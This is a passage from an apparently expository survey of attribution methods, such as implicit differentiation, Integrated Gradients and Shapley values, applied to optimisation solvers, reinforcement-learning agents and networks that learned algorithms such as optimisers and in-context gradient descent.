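At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to p is zero. When s is 12, this happens at p = 6. If s rises by 1, the slope at p = 6 falls by 2. The slope rises by 4 for each unit of p, so p must rise by 0.5 to bring it back to zero. The solution's sensitivity to s is therefore 0.5. With p* for the solution, the general formula is:

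∂p*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the settings. In this example H is 4, and the last factor, the rate at which the slope changes with the data, is −2. The formula also gives the sensitivities of b/a from the earlier division example when applied to the objective ½ap² − bp.

The formula uses only the solution, so a program doesn't have to differentiate every step the solver took, which can save a lot of computation. *Learning Set Functions with Implicit Differentiation* (Özcan, Shi and Ioannidis, 2024) discusses an earlier method that differentiated each step and used at most five, partly to limit computation. As with an iterative network's fixed point, the sensitivities don't show how the solver searched.

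The formula requires L to have second derivatives and H to be invertible. If L depends only on the sum of two settings, many pairs are equally good, so H has no inverse and the formula can't determine which setting should change.

The same constraints must also stay binding, meaning that the solution stays at their limits. Suppose the controller can't exceed a pressure of 7, and s rises from a baseline of 12 to 20. The pressure starts at 6, reaches 7 when s is 14, and stays there. Integrated Gradients averages a sensitivity of 0.5 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest, then multiplies by the change in s, 8, to get a score of 1, which is the actual change in pressure. A program that applied the formula along the whole path, without the limit, would give a score of 4.

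The usual remedy is to differentiate the KKT conditions, a larger set of equations that includes the constraints. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) notes that solving these equations can take too much computation and that they are not well defined for problems with discrete choices.

### The settings of a grinding machine

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to explain the recommended settings for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. An optimiser chooses the pressure and speed of the rolls so that the throughput and fineness predicted by a physics-based model are as close as possible to their targets. The 22 features include the targets and 20 numbers that describe the particle sizes in the incoming ore.

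Each explanation compares two operating points and divides the change in the recommended settings among the features. In one example, the operator asked for less throughput and a slightly coarser product, while the incoming ore was also coarser. The optimiser lowered the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. The scores credited the new fineness target with a fall of 3.5 bar and the coarser ore with a rise of 0.5 bar. (The researchers altered the figures for confidentiality but preserved their relative relationships.)

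To check the method, they compared its scores with those from KernelSHAP, using 1,000 samples, for 72 pairs of operating points. The correlation was above 0.99 for every single-number feature except one target, which they describe as independent of pressure. If both methods correctly score that target near zero, the low correlation may reflect only noise. For the 20 particle sizes, they compared only scores averaged over the dataset, which nearly coincided. This check is weaker because two methods can agree on average but differ on individual pairs.

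The new method took 8.6 seconds with five points along the path, while KernelSHAP took 362.9 seconds with 1,000 samples, hence the claim that the new method is over 40 times faster. But Darm and colleagues also found that KernelSHAP needs only about 100 samples for stable results, which took 38.1 seconds. The new method is four to five times faster than that.

GPT-5 turned the scores into short written explanations, and three experts gave informal feedback. The experts found the explanations helpful and accurate, but skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation. One didn't understand the section about SHAP values, and the researchers removed the raw scores. The experts could judge whether an explanation made engineering sense, but their feedback doesn't test whether it was faithful to the optimiser.

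Darm and colleagues call their method GradientSHAP, but the formula they give is Integrated Gradients, which doesn't always equal the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave different scores for b/a when one input doubled. They agree when the solution map is linear between the two operating points, and a smooth map is nearly linear over a small enough change. In the published example, the throughput target changed by less than 4%. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the researchers computed the sensitivities correctly, but little evidence about larger changes. All the solutions were also away from the machine's operating limits, so the study did not test what happens when a limit starts to bind.

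### Solutions that jump

Suppose a pump can run at any level p between 0 and 1, and running it at full power costs c. Minimising c·p gives p = 0 when c is positive and p = 1 when c is negative. When c is 0, every level is equally good. The solution is constant except for a jump at c = 0, so its sensitivity to c is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

If c falls from a baseline of 1 to −1, the pump switches on. Integrated Gradients gives c a score of 0, even though c is the only input that changed, because it averages sensitivities that are all zero. Completeness fails because integrating the gradient misses the jump in the output.

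The Shapley calculation compares solutions instead of slopes, so it gives c the full score of 1. To see how it divides credit, let c be the cost of electricity minus the payment for the pumped water. The cost falls from 4 in the baseline to 2 today, and the payment rises from 3 to 5.

| Today's values used | c | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Cost only | −1 | 1 |
| Payment only | −1 | 1 |
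| Both | −3 | 1 |

Whichever value changes first switches the pump on, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Integrated Gradients still gives both a score of 0.

Choosing another target scalar, such as the lowest achievable cost, can also avoid the problem. This cost is 0 when c is positive and c when c is negative, so it bends at c = 0 but doesn't jump. In this example it falls from 0 to −3, and both methods give each feature −1.5. These scores explain how much money the changes saved, but not why the pump switched on.

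Jumps can happen without constraints too. If L has two local minima, a small change in the data can change which one is lower, and the best solution then jumps from one to the other. The derivative formula describes only how the current minimum shifts.

*Machines Explaining Linear Programs* (Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) tested gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on small optimisation problems. Some were linear programs like the pump problem, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Others also required whole-number solutions. The scores were mostly reasonable when a problem had a single best solution.

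One problem was to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. In one version, a valuable item was too heavy to fit, and the gradient-based methods gave positive scores to the weights of several other items, as if making them heavier would increase the value of the contents. The true derivative is almost always zero, because a slightly heavier item usually still fits, so these scores must come from an approximation in the software. Occlusion, which removes each item and solves the problem again, gave reasonable scores.

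When several solutions were equally good, the scores depended on which one the solver returned. Steinmann and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance fails for linear programs. Arguably, though, solvers that break ties differently compute different solution maps, in which case their scores should differ. Either way, a user who doesn't know about the tie could mistake an arbitrary choice by the solver for an effect of the data. Solving the problem again doesn't remove this risk, because the solver may switch to another equally good solution after an irrelevant change.

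All the methods also gave misleading scores when the solution depended partly on an implicit rule that quantities can't be negative. They couldn't score the rule because it wasn't part of the data. One remedy is to score constraints as well. In the pressure example, removing the limit when s is 20 would raise the pressure from 7 to 10, so the limit lowers it by 3. *pyoptexplain* (2026), a paper on a software library for explaining optimisation models, cites a framework that calculates Shapley values for the constraints and parameters of a schedule.

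### The cost in solves

Calculating Shapley values exactly means solving the problem for every set of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. The grinding study has 22 features, which form about 4.2 million sets. At the speed of the 1,000-sample KernelSHAP run, one exact explanation would take more than two weeks.

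Grouping features greatly reduces the number of solves. If the 20 particle sizes count as one feature, only three features remain, and eight solves are enough. Grouping also prevents impossible combinations. Each of the 20 numbers is the percentage of ore that passes through a sieve of a given size, so the percentage can't fall as the holes get larger. Mixing individual numbers from two ores can break this rule. Every point on the straight path of Integrated Gradients follows the rule, because it is a blend of two possible ores.

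A mixed problem may also have no solution. For example, yesterday's generators may be unable to meet today's demand. The analyst then has to choose a payoff for that set of features, and the choice will affect the scores.

Occlusion needs only one extra solve per group. Steinmann and colleagues applied it to a model of a house with solar panels, which had over 40,000 variables because it covered every hour of a year. They removed one month at a time and found that April had the largest influence on the battery's capacity and that June, July and August had none. This is plausible because a battery is especially useful when sunny days alternate with long evenings. But as with the paired image patches, removing one month at a time would miss two months that each required the same large battery. Shapley values would credit both but would need 4,096 solves for the 12 months.

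### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

American grid operators decide how much each generator should produce by solving an optimisation problem every five minutes. Van Hentenryck describes neural networks that learn to return solutions to such problems much faster than a solver can. The simplest are trained on a solver's answers.

Attribution scores for a network that imitates a solver explain the network, and may not explain the solver. Suppose a network imitates the pump's solution map but replaces the jump with a steep ramp from 1 to 0 between c = −0.1 and c = 0.1. When c falls from 1 to −1, Integrated Gradients now gives c the full score of 1. That score is correct for the network and looks sensible for the optimiser. But at c = 0.05 the network outputs 0.25, and its gradient reflects a partial response that the optimal solution doesn't have.

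As with the two division programs, the network must also match the solver on the altered inputs that an attribution method uses. These inputs may mix yesterday's and today's data in ways the network never saw in training, so its output may be far from optimal. Comparing the network with the solver on those mixtures would show whether this affects the attribution scores.

Networks of this kind rarely satisfy a problem's constraints exactly, so Van Hentenryck adds a repair layer that adjusts the output. If the generators produce too little in total, one such layer raises each generator's output the same fraction of the way towards its maximum. Suppose two generators can each produce up to 100 megawatts, the network predicts 60 and 30, and demand is 100. The layer raises these to about 63.6 and 36.4.

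If the trained part of the network ignored demand, attribution would still credit demand for the final output, because the repair layer uses it. This credit is correct for the system as a whole, but someone who wants to know what the network learned should explain the unrepaired output.

### Algorithm settings and components as players

Shapley values can also explain an optimiser's performance. The players are parts of the algorithm, and the payoff measures how well it works.

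van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics*, studied two algorithms that search by repeatedly generating and selecting candidate solutions. Both have modules that a user can switch on, off or replace. The team ran 52,128 configurations on 24 test functions and measured how quickly each one found good solutions. They then trained a tree model for each function to predict performance from the configuration and used TreeSHAP to explain its predictions. The scores therefore describe the tree model, although it fitted the data almost perfectly.

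One of the algorithms, CMA-ES, draws its candidates from a probability distribution, which its covariance adaptation module reshapes as the search proceeds. Switching this module off consistently reduced the predicted performance. Retaining the best candidates from earlier rounds helped on some functions and hurt on others. The team also suggest including the random seed as a player, since a large score for it would mean that performance depends on luck.

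A module can score well even if the best configuration doesn't use it. On functions with 30 variables, the best all-round version of CMA-ES had covariance adaptation switched off, although switching it on would have made almost no difference. Shapley values average over many configurations, including poor ones, and a module may help most of them without improving the best.

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, explain an algorithm's individual choices. Bayesian optimisation is useful when each trial is expensive. It predicts the result of every possible trial, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and in this version proposes the trial that minimises:

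predicted result − λ × uncertainty

A larger λ makes the algorithm explore more. The players are the parameters of the proposed trial, and the payoff is the value of this formula. Because Shapley values are linear, each parameter's score splits into a part for the predicted result and a part for the uncertainty. A user can therefore see whether a parameter's value made the proposal attractive because it was expected to give a good result or because it would provide information. This comes closer to explaining the procedure than the previous examples, because the payoff is the criterion the algorithm uses to choose trials.

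One study tested whether Shapley values could help a person adjust a robotic suit that supports the wearer's back. Using preference data from 15 people, the researchers simulated teams in which a simulated human could replace the algorithm's proposals. The team that used Shapley values to decide when to intervene did better than the algorithm alone and the other teams for all 15 people, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10. The simulated human was another Bayesian optimiser that started with 90 data points, so the experiment doesn't show that a real person could use the values as effectively. When the researchers drastically reduced the simulated human's prior knowledge, every team did worse than the algorithm alone.

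*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. It uses several different payoffs. One measures performance when a chosen set of hyperparameters takes its tuned values and the rest keep their defaults. Another measures the best performance that tuning only that set could achieve.

On a language-modelling task, the payoff based on the tuned values gave most of the credit to the initial learning rate. The payoff based on possible tuning gave the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum equal credit, because tuning either one could have produced a similar improvement. A user who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that momentum wasn't worth tuning.

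Calculating the second payoff directly requires a full tuning run for every subset of the hyperparameters, or 1,024 runs for ten hyperparameters. Wever and colleagues reduce the computation by using a model that predicts performance. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also calculates Shapley values from such models. The scores then depend on how well the model predicts the performance of untested combinations.

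Wever and colleagues also used Shapley values to look for faults in tuning programs. They deliberately built two faulty programs, one that tuned each hyperparameter separately and one that could not tune the most important hyperparameter. The scores revealed both faults, but both were severe, so it remains unclear whether the method would reveal subtler ones.

Language models can now write complete optimisation algorithms, and *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) proposes attributing the performance of these algorithms to their components and hyperparameters. This is easier than attributing the performance of a learned optimiser, which may have no labelled components to switch off. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) applies a similar idea by learning which features of an algorithm's code correlate with performance and using them to guide the language model's next attempt.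 A correlated feature may not improve the algorithm, since good algorithms may share it for other reasons. Researchers could test this by changing only that feature and rerunning the algorithm.

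## Can attribution explain an agent that acts over many steps?

Attribution can show which parts of an agent's input affected its next action, but it can't by itself show what strategy the action was part of. Because an agent's actions have consequences, there are also several quantities to explain, including the choice of action and how well the agent does. A feature can determine the action without affecting how well the agent does.

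In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as a game screen, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The agent is trained to maximize its return, which is the total reward from some point onwards.

### Claims drawn from Atari saliency maps

Researchers make saliency maps for game-playing agents much as they do for image classifiers, with an action's score as the target scalar. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested three kinds in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Jacobian maps use the gradient of the action scores with respect to the pixels. Perturbation maps show how much the policy changes when one small region at a time is blurred. Object maps show how the estimated return of each action changes when a whole object, such as an enemy, is painted over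 with the background colour.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall, called a "tunnel", can destroy many bricks from behind. Saliency maps for trained agents often highlight the area around a tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues looked for claims of this kind in 90 papers and found 46, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. In the submarine game Seaquest, researchers suspected that their agent ignored its oxygen supply, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Another team suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the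 agent went past without eating it. The same team turned the formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before, though this no longer worked.

The extra evidence supported the claim in all three cases, so people can form correct hypotheses from maps. But we can't infer from three published successes how many of the other 43 claims would hold up if tested, and it is hard to think of a test for some of them. For example, one paper claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

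### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring a patch of the screen, like deleting part of a photograph in a deletion test, can produce an image unlike any the network saw in training. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by using Toybox, which has versions of several Atari games that let researchers move objects or change the score. The game then draws a normal screen from the altered state. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, where the player walks along a grid of paths and avoids enemies.

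In a test on Breakout, researchers shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent aimed at tunnels wherever they were, the bright area on the saliency map should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the paddle and ball to the far left, but the pattern still didn't follow the tunnel. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The researchers did not test this directly by measuring whether the agent hit the ball towards the shifted tunnels.

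In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The agent may have used the score to track its position in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the researchers single out the resets and random numbers as damaging its performance. The score's brightness in the saliency maps changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game, even though the agent played quite differently.

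For object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes only one of these four correlations as statistically significant, while the table in the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. The discrepancy matters little, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and successive frames of a game are too alike for ordinary p-values to be reliable.

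The third test examined the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames of play, an enemy's distance showed no consistent relation to its brightness in the object maps. Atrey and colleagues then moved enemies closer or farther away, and the correlations stayed within 0.07 of zero.

They report the same result for perturbation maps, but their figures suggest something slightly different. During normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation remained clearly different from zero, at −0.13. That enemy had the most data, so there may also be small effects for the others. The perturbation maps therefore gave some support to the impression that close enemies were brighter, but distance itself seems to have had little effect on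 brightness. This illustrates the need for intervention better than finding no correlation at all would.

### A defence of the maps

The maps may have been accurate even when the researchers' hypotheses about the agent were wrong. Nothing in training forces an agent to treat a tunnel on the left like a tunnel on the right, especially if its tunnels usually appear in one place. If the network responds to tunnels only there, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The Amidar maps also correctly highlighted the displayed score as an input that mattered, since changing only the score changed how well the agent played. Some of the drop in performance may have come from unfamiliar scores, but a network that ignored the score would have played exactly as before. The maps did not show how the agent used the score.

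Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses and interventions to test them. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and emphasise their testing method, so their results don't show how often claims about other agents would fail.

Another defence is that the maps measured the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent estimates a return of 5 for moving up, 3 for left and 1 for right, so it moves up. Blurring a cloud lowers all three estimates by 2. A method that measures the total change would highlight the cloud, although the agent still prefers up by the same margin. Blurring a ladder lowers only the estimate for up, from 5 to 2, and the agent now moves left. *Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2020) proposed a perturbation method that targets the chosen action, so it would favour the ladder over the cloud.

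This better explains why the agent moved up, but it would not have settled whether the agent aims at tunnels, because that claim is about what the agent does over many frames and with tunnels in many places. Even a perfectly targeted map of one frame can fit several such claims.

### The action, the predicted return and the achieved return

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that people often compute attributions for one quantity and draw conclusions about another. Many agents contain a value function, a network that predicts the return from the current state. Several teams had applied SHAP to this network to explain their agents. The resulting scores show what raised or lowered the prediction, but a feature can help predict success without affecting what the agent does.

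Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three targets, each with its own coalition payoff:

- For the action, the payoff is the probability of choosing it when the agent knows only some features.
- For the predicted return, the payoff is the best estimate of the return that someone could make from those features. The agent itself still sees everything.
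- For the achieved return, the payoff is the return the agent would actually get if it knew only those features whenever it visited this state, and everything in all other states.

The first target has to be a probability because many actions have no meaningful average. If a program codes left as 0, straight on as 1 and right as 2, an agent that turns left half the time and right half the time has an average action of 1, or "straight on", which it never chooses. Some earlier applications of SHAP averaged action codes in this way.

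Their example is a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. The second points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first sign would have led to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the trip with a return of −1.

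Beechey and colleagues fill in unknown features using the conditional payoff, averaged over the states the agent visits. The car passes each sign once per trip, so when no features are known, it is equally likely to be at either sign.

| Number to explain | Nothing known | Direction only | Distance only | Both known | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
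| First sign: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| First sign: achieved return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second sign: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second sign: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Second sign: achieved return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |

At the first sign, the same two features correctly get a positive score for the car's action, a negative score for its prediction and a zero score for its achieved return. The sign made the car turn right. It also revealed that the car was still far from its destination, which lowered the prediction. It did not affect the achieved return, because either turn would have led to an equally good route. A car that could not read the second sign would guess wrong half the time and average (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points, so reading it is worth 9 − 4 = 5 points, which the two features share.

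The distance gets half the credit even though Beechey and colleagues describe the car as just following the arrows. On this trip, the distance reveals the direction as well as the arrow does, so the conditional payoff gives them equal credit, as it did with the copied feature in the tabular example. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the scores for a car that turns at random whenever the arrow is hidden. For the first turn, the direction then scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0.

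### Information that helps, informs or misleads

The code-breaking game Mastermind is a less artificial case. In the version Beechey and colleagues use, the secret code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess loses a point. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has a large positive score for the agent's next guess and for the return it achieves, because a player without the clue would have more codes to choose from. The clue's score for the predicted return is strongly negative, because if no letters had been in the right place, the code could only have been BB and the agent would have been certain to win on its next guess.

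The predicted return can also be uninformative. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position. Every square therefore scores zero, even the two noughts in a row that the agent must block. Attributing the achieved return instead gives those two squares the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

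True information can even reduce the return an agent achieves. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid in which the agent starts on one of two squares in the bottom row. It has to move east from square 1 and north from every other square on its route. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and bumping into a wall wastes a move. The features are the agent's coordinates, x and y.

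| Known coordinates | Chance of the right move on square 1 | Return from square 1 | Chance of the right move on square 2 | Return from square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

On square 1, an agent that knows neither coordinate nearly always tries to go north and hits the wall. It needs seven attempts on average, so it wastes six moves and its return falls from 6 to 0. The calculation has to include all of these attempts, because the agent lacks the same information each time.

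The Shapley values for square 1 are 4 for x and 2 for y. For square 2, they are about 0.33 and −0.17. On square 2, knowing only y tells the agent that it is in the bottom row, where it may be on square 1 and need to go east. This makes the agent less likely to choose the right move than if it knew neither x nor y. But an agent that already knows x loses nothing by also knowing y, so the negative score doesn't mean that removing y from the input would help.

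Even experts can easily misread these scores. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why, in a game about a taxi that collects a passenger, the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate. They later found that they had swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation had seemed convincing because it covered only some combinations of known features, and some of those did fit. They now use the mistake as an example of the care that Shapley values require.

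Beechey and colleagues checked another interpretation more carefully. In Minesweeper, the player opens squares on a grid and loses by opening a mine. Some unopened squares that hid mines had negative scores for the achieved return. The researchers suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, so they computed scores for the probability of opening each square. These were positive, as expected, which supports the explanation, although both sets of scores rely on the same assumptions about how the agent acts when features are unknown. Training an agent that can't see which squares are unopened would have been a more independent test, but it would have produced a different agent.

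### Approximating the scores

Shapley values can be calculated exactly only for small games, because the payoff of every set of features is an average over the states the agent visits. The Minesweeper grid, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit. The achieved return is the hardest quantity to attribute because its payoff depends on what happens after the action.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the scores. To explain the achieved return, one network learns to predict how the agent would act with some features hidden. A second learns to predict the resulting returns, and a third learns to estimate Shapley values from those returns. Like OperatorSHAP's explainer, the third network produces scores for a new state in a single pass.

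They measured the networks' accuracy on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, for which they could calculate the exact values. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, averaged over 20 training runs. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per score. That would be minor for a score of 2.5 but serious for a score of 0.25, so how useful the estimates are depends on the size of the true scores. Errors also accumulate. The third network was less accurate when it learned from the other two networks' estimates than when it learned from exact payoffs.

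Skipping the network that estimates payoffs can avoid some of this error. For each payoff used to train the Shapley network, the program instead picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. A single state gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and gave scores as accurate as those learned from exact payoffs. The test covered only the agent's choice of action, and matching states may be harder to find in a game where the agent rarely sees the same thing twice.

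The method can also explain an agent while it is still learning. An explanation may become wrong as the agent's policy changes, so Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks along with the agent. With one or two network updates per agent update, the networks' error rose sharply when the agent's play improved quickly, but it stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

They also trained the networks on much larger versions of Mastermind, the largest with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Encouragingly, training took about as many updates as it did for versions with 24 and 30 features. There are no exact values to compare against for these games, so the networks' accuracy is unknown. A low training error for the Shapley network shows only that its scores agree with the estimated payoffs, which could be wrong.

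One position from the largest game serves as a plausibility check. The clues from recent guesses, which were enough to work out the letters of the code, have the highest scores, and the empty rows score about zero. This looks sensible, but it is only one position.

### From one decision to a whole run

The scores so far explain one state at a time, but people who use an agent often want to know what drives its behaviour in general. Averaging the scores over all the states an agent visits does not show this. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for the probability of an action, the average is zero for every feature. The scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and these cancel out. In the road-sign example, the direction scores 0.25 for turning right at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Scores for the predicted return also average to zero.

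The achieved return doesn't have this problem, because its baseline is what the agent would achieve in a particular state without information. The 2023 paper also defines a version for whole runs, in which the agent lacks the hidden features in every state. In the small grid, x scores 1.43 and y scores 0.64 on this version, so x is more important to the agent's overall performance. A designer could use these scores to decide which sensor to improve.

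Scores for a whole run still don't show which decision determined the outcome. If a Sokoban agent makes the puzzle unsolvable with an early push, nothing it observes afterwards can affect whether it succeeds, so every feature in the later states scores zero for the achieved return. Someone who explained only the final moves would find nothing wrong with them. Computing the scores at every earlier state could locate the push if hiding some of what the agent saw there would have changed its move. If the agent would have made the same push whatever it saw, the features in that state score zero too. Trying a different push and letting the agent finish the puzzle would reveal the mistake in either case.

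The scores also don't show whether an agent plans ahead. If an agent that plans and one that has memorised what to do in each position always act alike, their actions and achieved returns get the same scores, as with the two division programs. Finding out whether either agent plans requires examining what happens inside its network.

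## What evidence has identified the algorithm a network learned?

Researchers have identified learned algorithms mainly by reading a network's weights, measuring its internal states, and observing the effects of changing both. Attribution helped in several of these cases, usually as a derivative taken inside the network or compared across many internal states, but it rarely identified the algorithm on its own. The best-understood networks are also small. They include optimisers that receive one gradient at a time, transformers that fit a linear rule, and a Sokoban agent with 1.29 million parameters.

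### Learned optimisers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to act as optimisers on four tasks, ranging from random linear regressions to training a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. The optimiser computes each parameter's update separately from the current gradient and an internal state. On every task, the learned optimisers achieved a lower average loss over a training run than three carefully tuned standard optimisers.

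To find out why, the researchers held the internal state fixed and plotted the output against the gradient, a curve they call the update function. Each familiar technique gives the curve a recognisable shape.

| Technique | Effect | Shape of the update function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Moves in proportion to the gradient | Straight line |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the effect of very large gradients | Line that flattens at both ends |
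| Momentum | Keeps moving in the direction of recent gradients | Line that shifts up or down |
| RMSProp | Takes smaller steps after large gradients | Line that becomes less steep |

The slope of the curve measures how sensitive the update is to the gradient, so it is a simple attribution. It is also the optimiser's effective learning rate. A single slope provides little information about the procedure, much less than the way the whole curve changes with the internal state.

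The learned update functions flattened for large gradients, which is a soft form of clipping. Some gradients were large enough to reach the flat part on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, but the clipping mattered less in linear regression because the gradients mostly stayed on the straight part.

Finding momentum required looking at how the state changes. Ordinary momentum keeps a running total v of past gradients g:

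v ← βv + g

In momentum, β sets how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. If β is 0.9, a gradient still has about 73% of its original weight three steps later. A learned optimiser has many internal numbers instead of a single velocity, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at zero, searched for a fixed point of the internal state, and computed the Jacobian there. Its eigenvalues measure how quickly disturbances fade in different directions, as β does for momentum. In the optimiser trained on the Rosenbrock function, one direction dominated, and moving the state along it shifted the update function up or down. In some optimisers, the eigenvalue exactly matched the best β for ordinary momentum, and performance matched that of momentum with this β.

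Two of the optimisers had also learned a learning-rate schedule, which the researchers found by holding the gradient at zero. The internal state still drifted from its starting point to a fixed point, and the slope of the update function changed along the way. No gradient causes this drift, so scores for past gradients can't explain it.

Holding the gradient at other values revealed a further mechanism, in which large gradients pulled the state towards fixed points where the slope was shallower. The effect resembles that of RMSProp, but the optimiser achieves it differently.

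The optimiser for the digit classifier also used different effective learning rates for different layers, although its only input was the gradient. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this finding "correlative, not causal", since the optimiser may be responding to something else that differs between layers. They also lack an overall account of how the mechanisms fit together. Removing one mechanism at a time would help to show how much each contributes to the optimiser's advantage.

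### Reading a rule from a sensitivity

Transformers can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. In the simplest test, the prompt contains pairs of inputs x and outputs y that follow a hidden linear rule, y = w·x, and then a new input x_test. The rule changes with every prompt, so the network needs a general procedure for fitting it.

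Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed how a single attention layer could do this. Suppose gradient descent starts with w = 0 and takes one step to reduce the squared error on N examples, with learning rate η. Its prediction for the new input is then:

(η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test)

Attention compares the new input with every earlier one and adds up stored values, each weighted by its comparison score. If the stored values are the yᵢ and the layer omits softmax, the usual step that turns the scores into percentages, attention computes exactly this sum. The layer therefore carries out a step of gradient descent without explicitly computing w.

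A trained layer might not implement gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared its sensitivities, the derivatives of its prediction with respect to x_test, with those of gradient descent. Because the prediction is linear in x_test, these derivatives are the weights w that the layer has in effect fitted. For example, suppose the prompt pairs (1, 0) with 3 and (1, 1) with 5. The weights (3, 2) fit both examples exactly, but one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives (4, 2.5). Sensitivities of 4 and 2.5 would therefore suggest one gradient step, while 3 and 2 would suggest a method that solves the problem completely.

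On 10,000 new prompts, the trained layer's sensitivities closely matched those of gradient descent in both direction and size. Comparing directions alone would have been a weak test, because different methods can give vectors that point in almost the same direction. In the example, (4, 2.5) and (3, 2) come from different methods but have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that even a close match leaves room for a different algorithm, so they ran three more tests:

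- They averaged the trained weights with weights they had constructed to perform gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, the averaged layer performed just as well as either original.
- They changed the range of the inputs, and the layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent.
- They applied the layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single use. With the same damping for both, its loss fell just as it did for gradient descent.

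The first test is the most convincing, because it compares the weights themselves, and the weights determine everything the layer computes.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps and behaved more like GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs to correct for a loss that curves more steeply in some directions than others. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune two GD++ settings for each layer, and with ten adjustable settings an accidental match is more likely. Averaging the weights also increased the loss, even after the simple rescaling.

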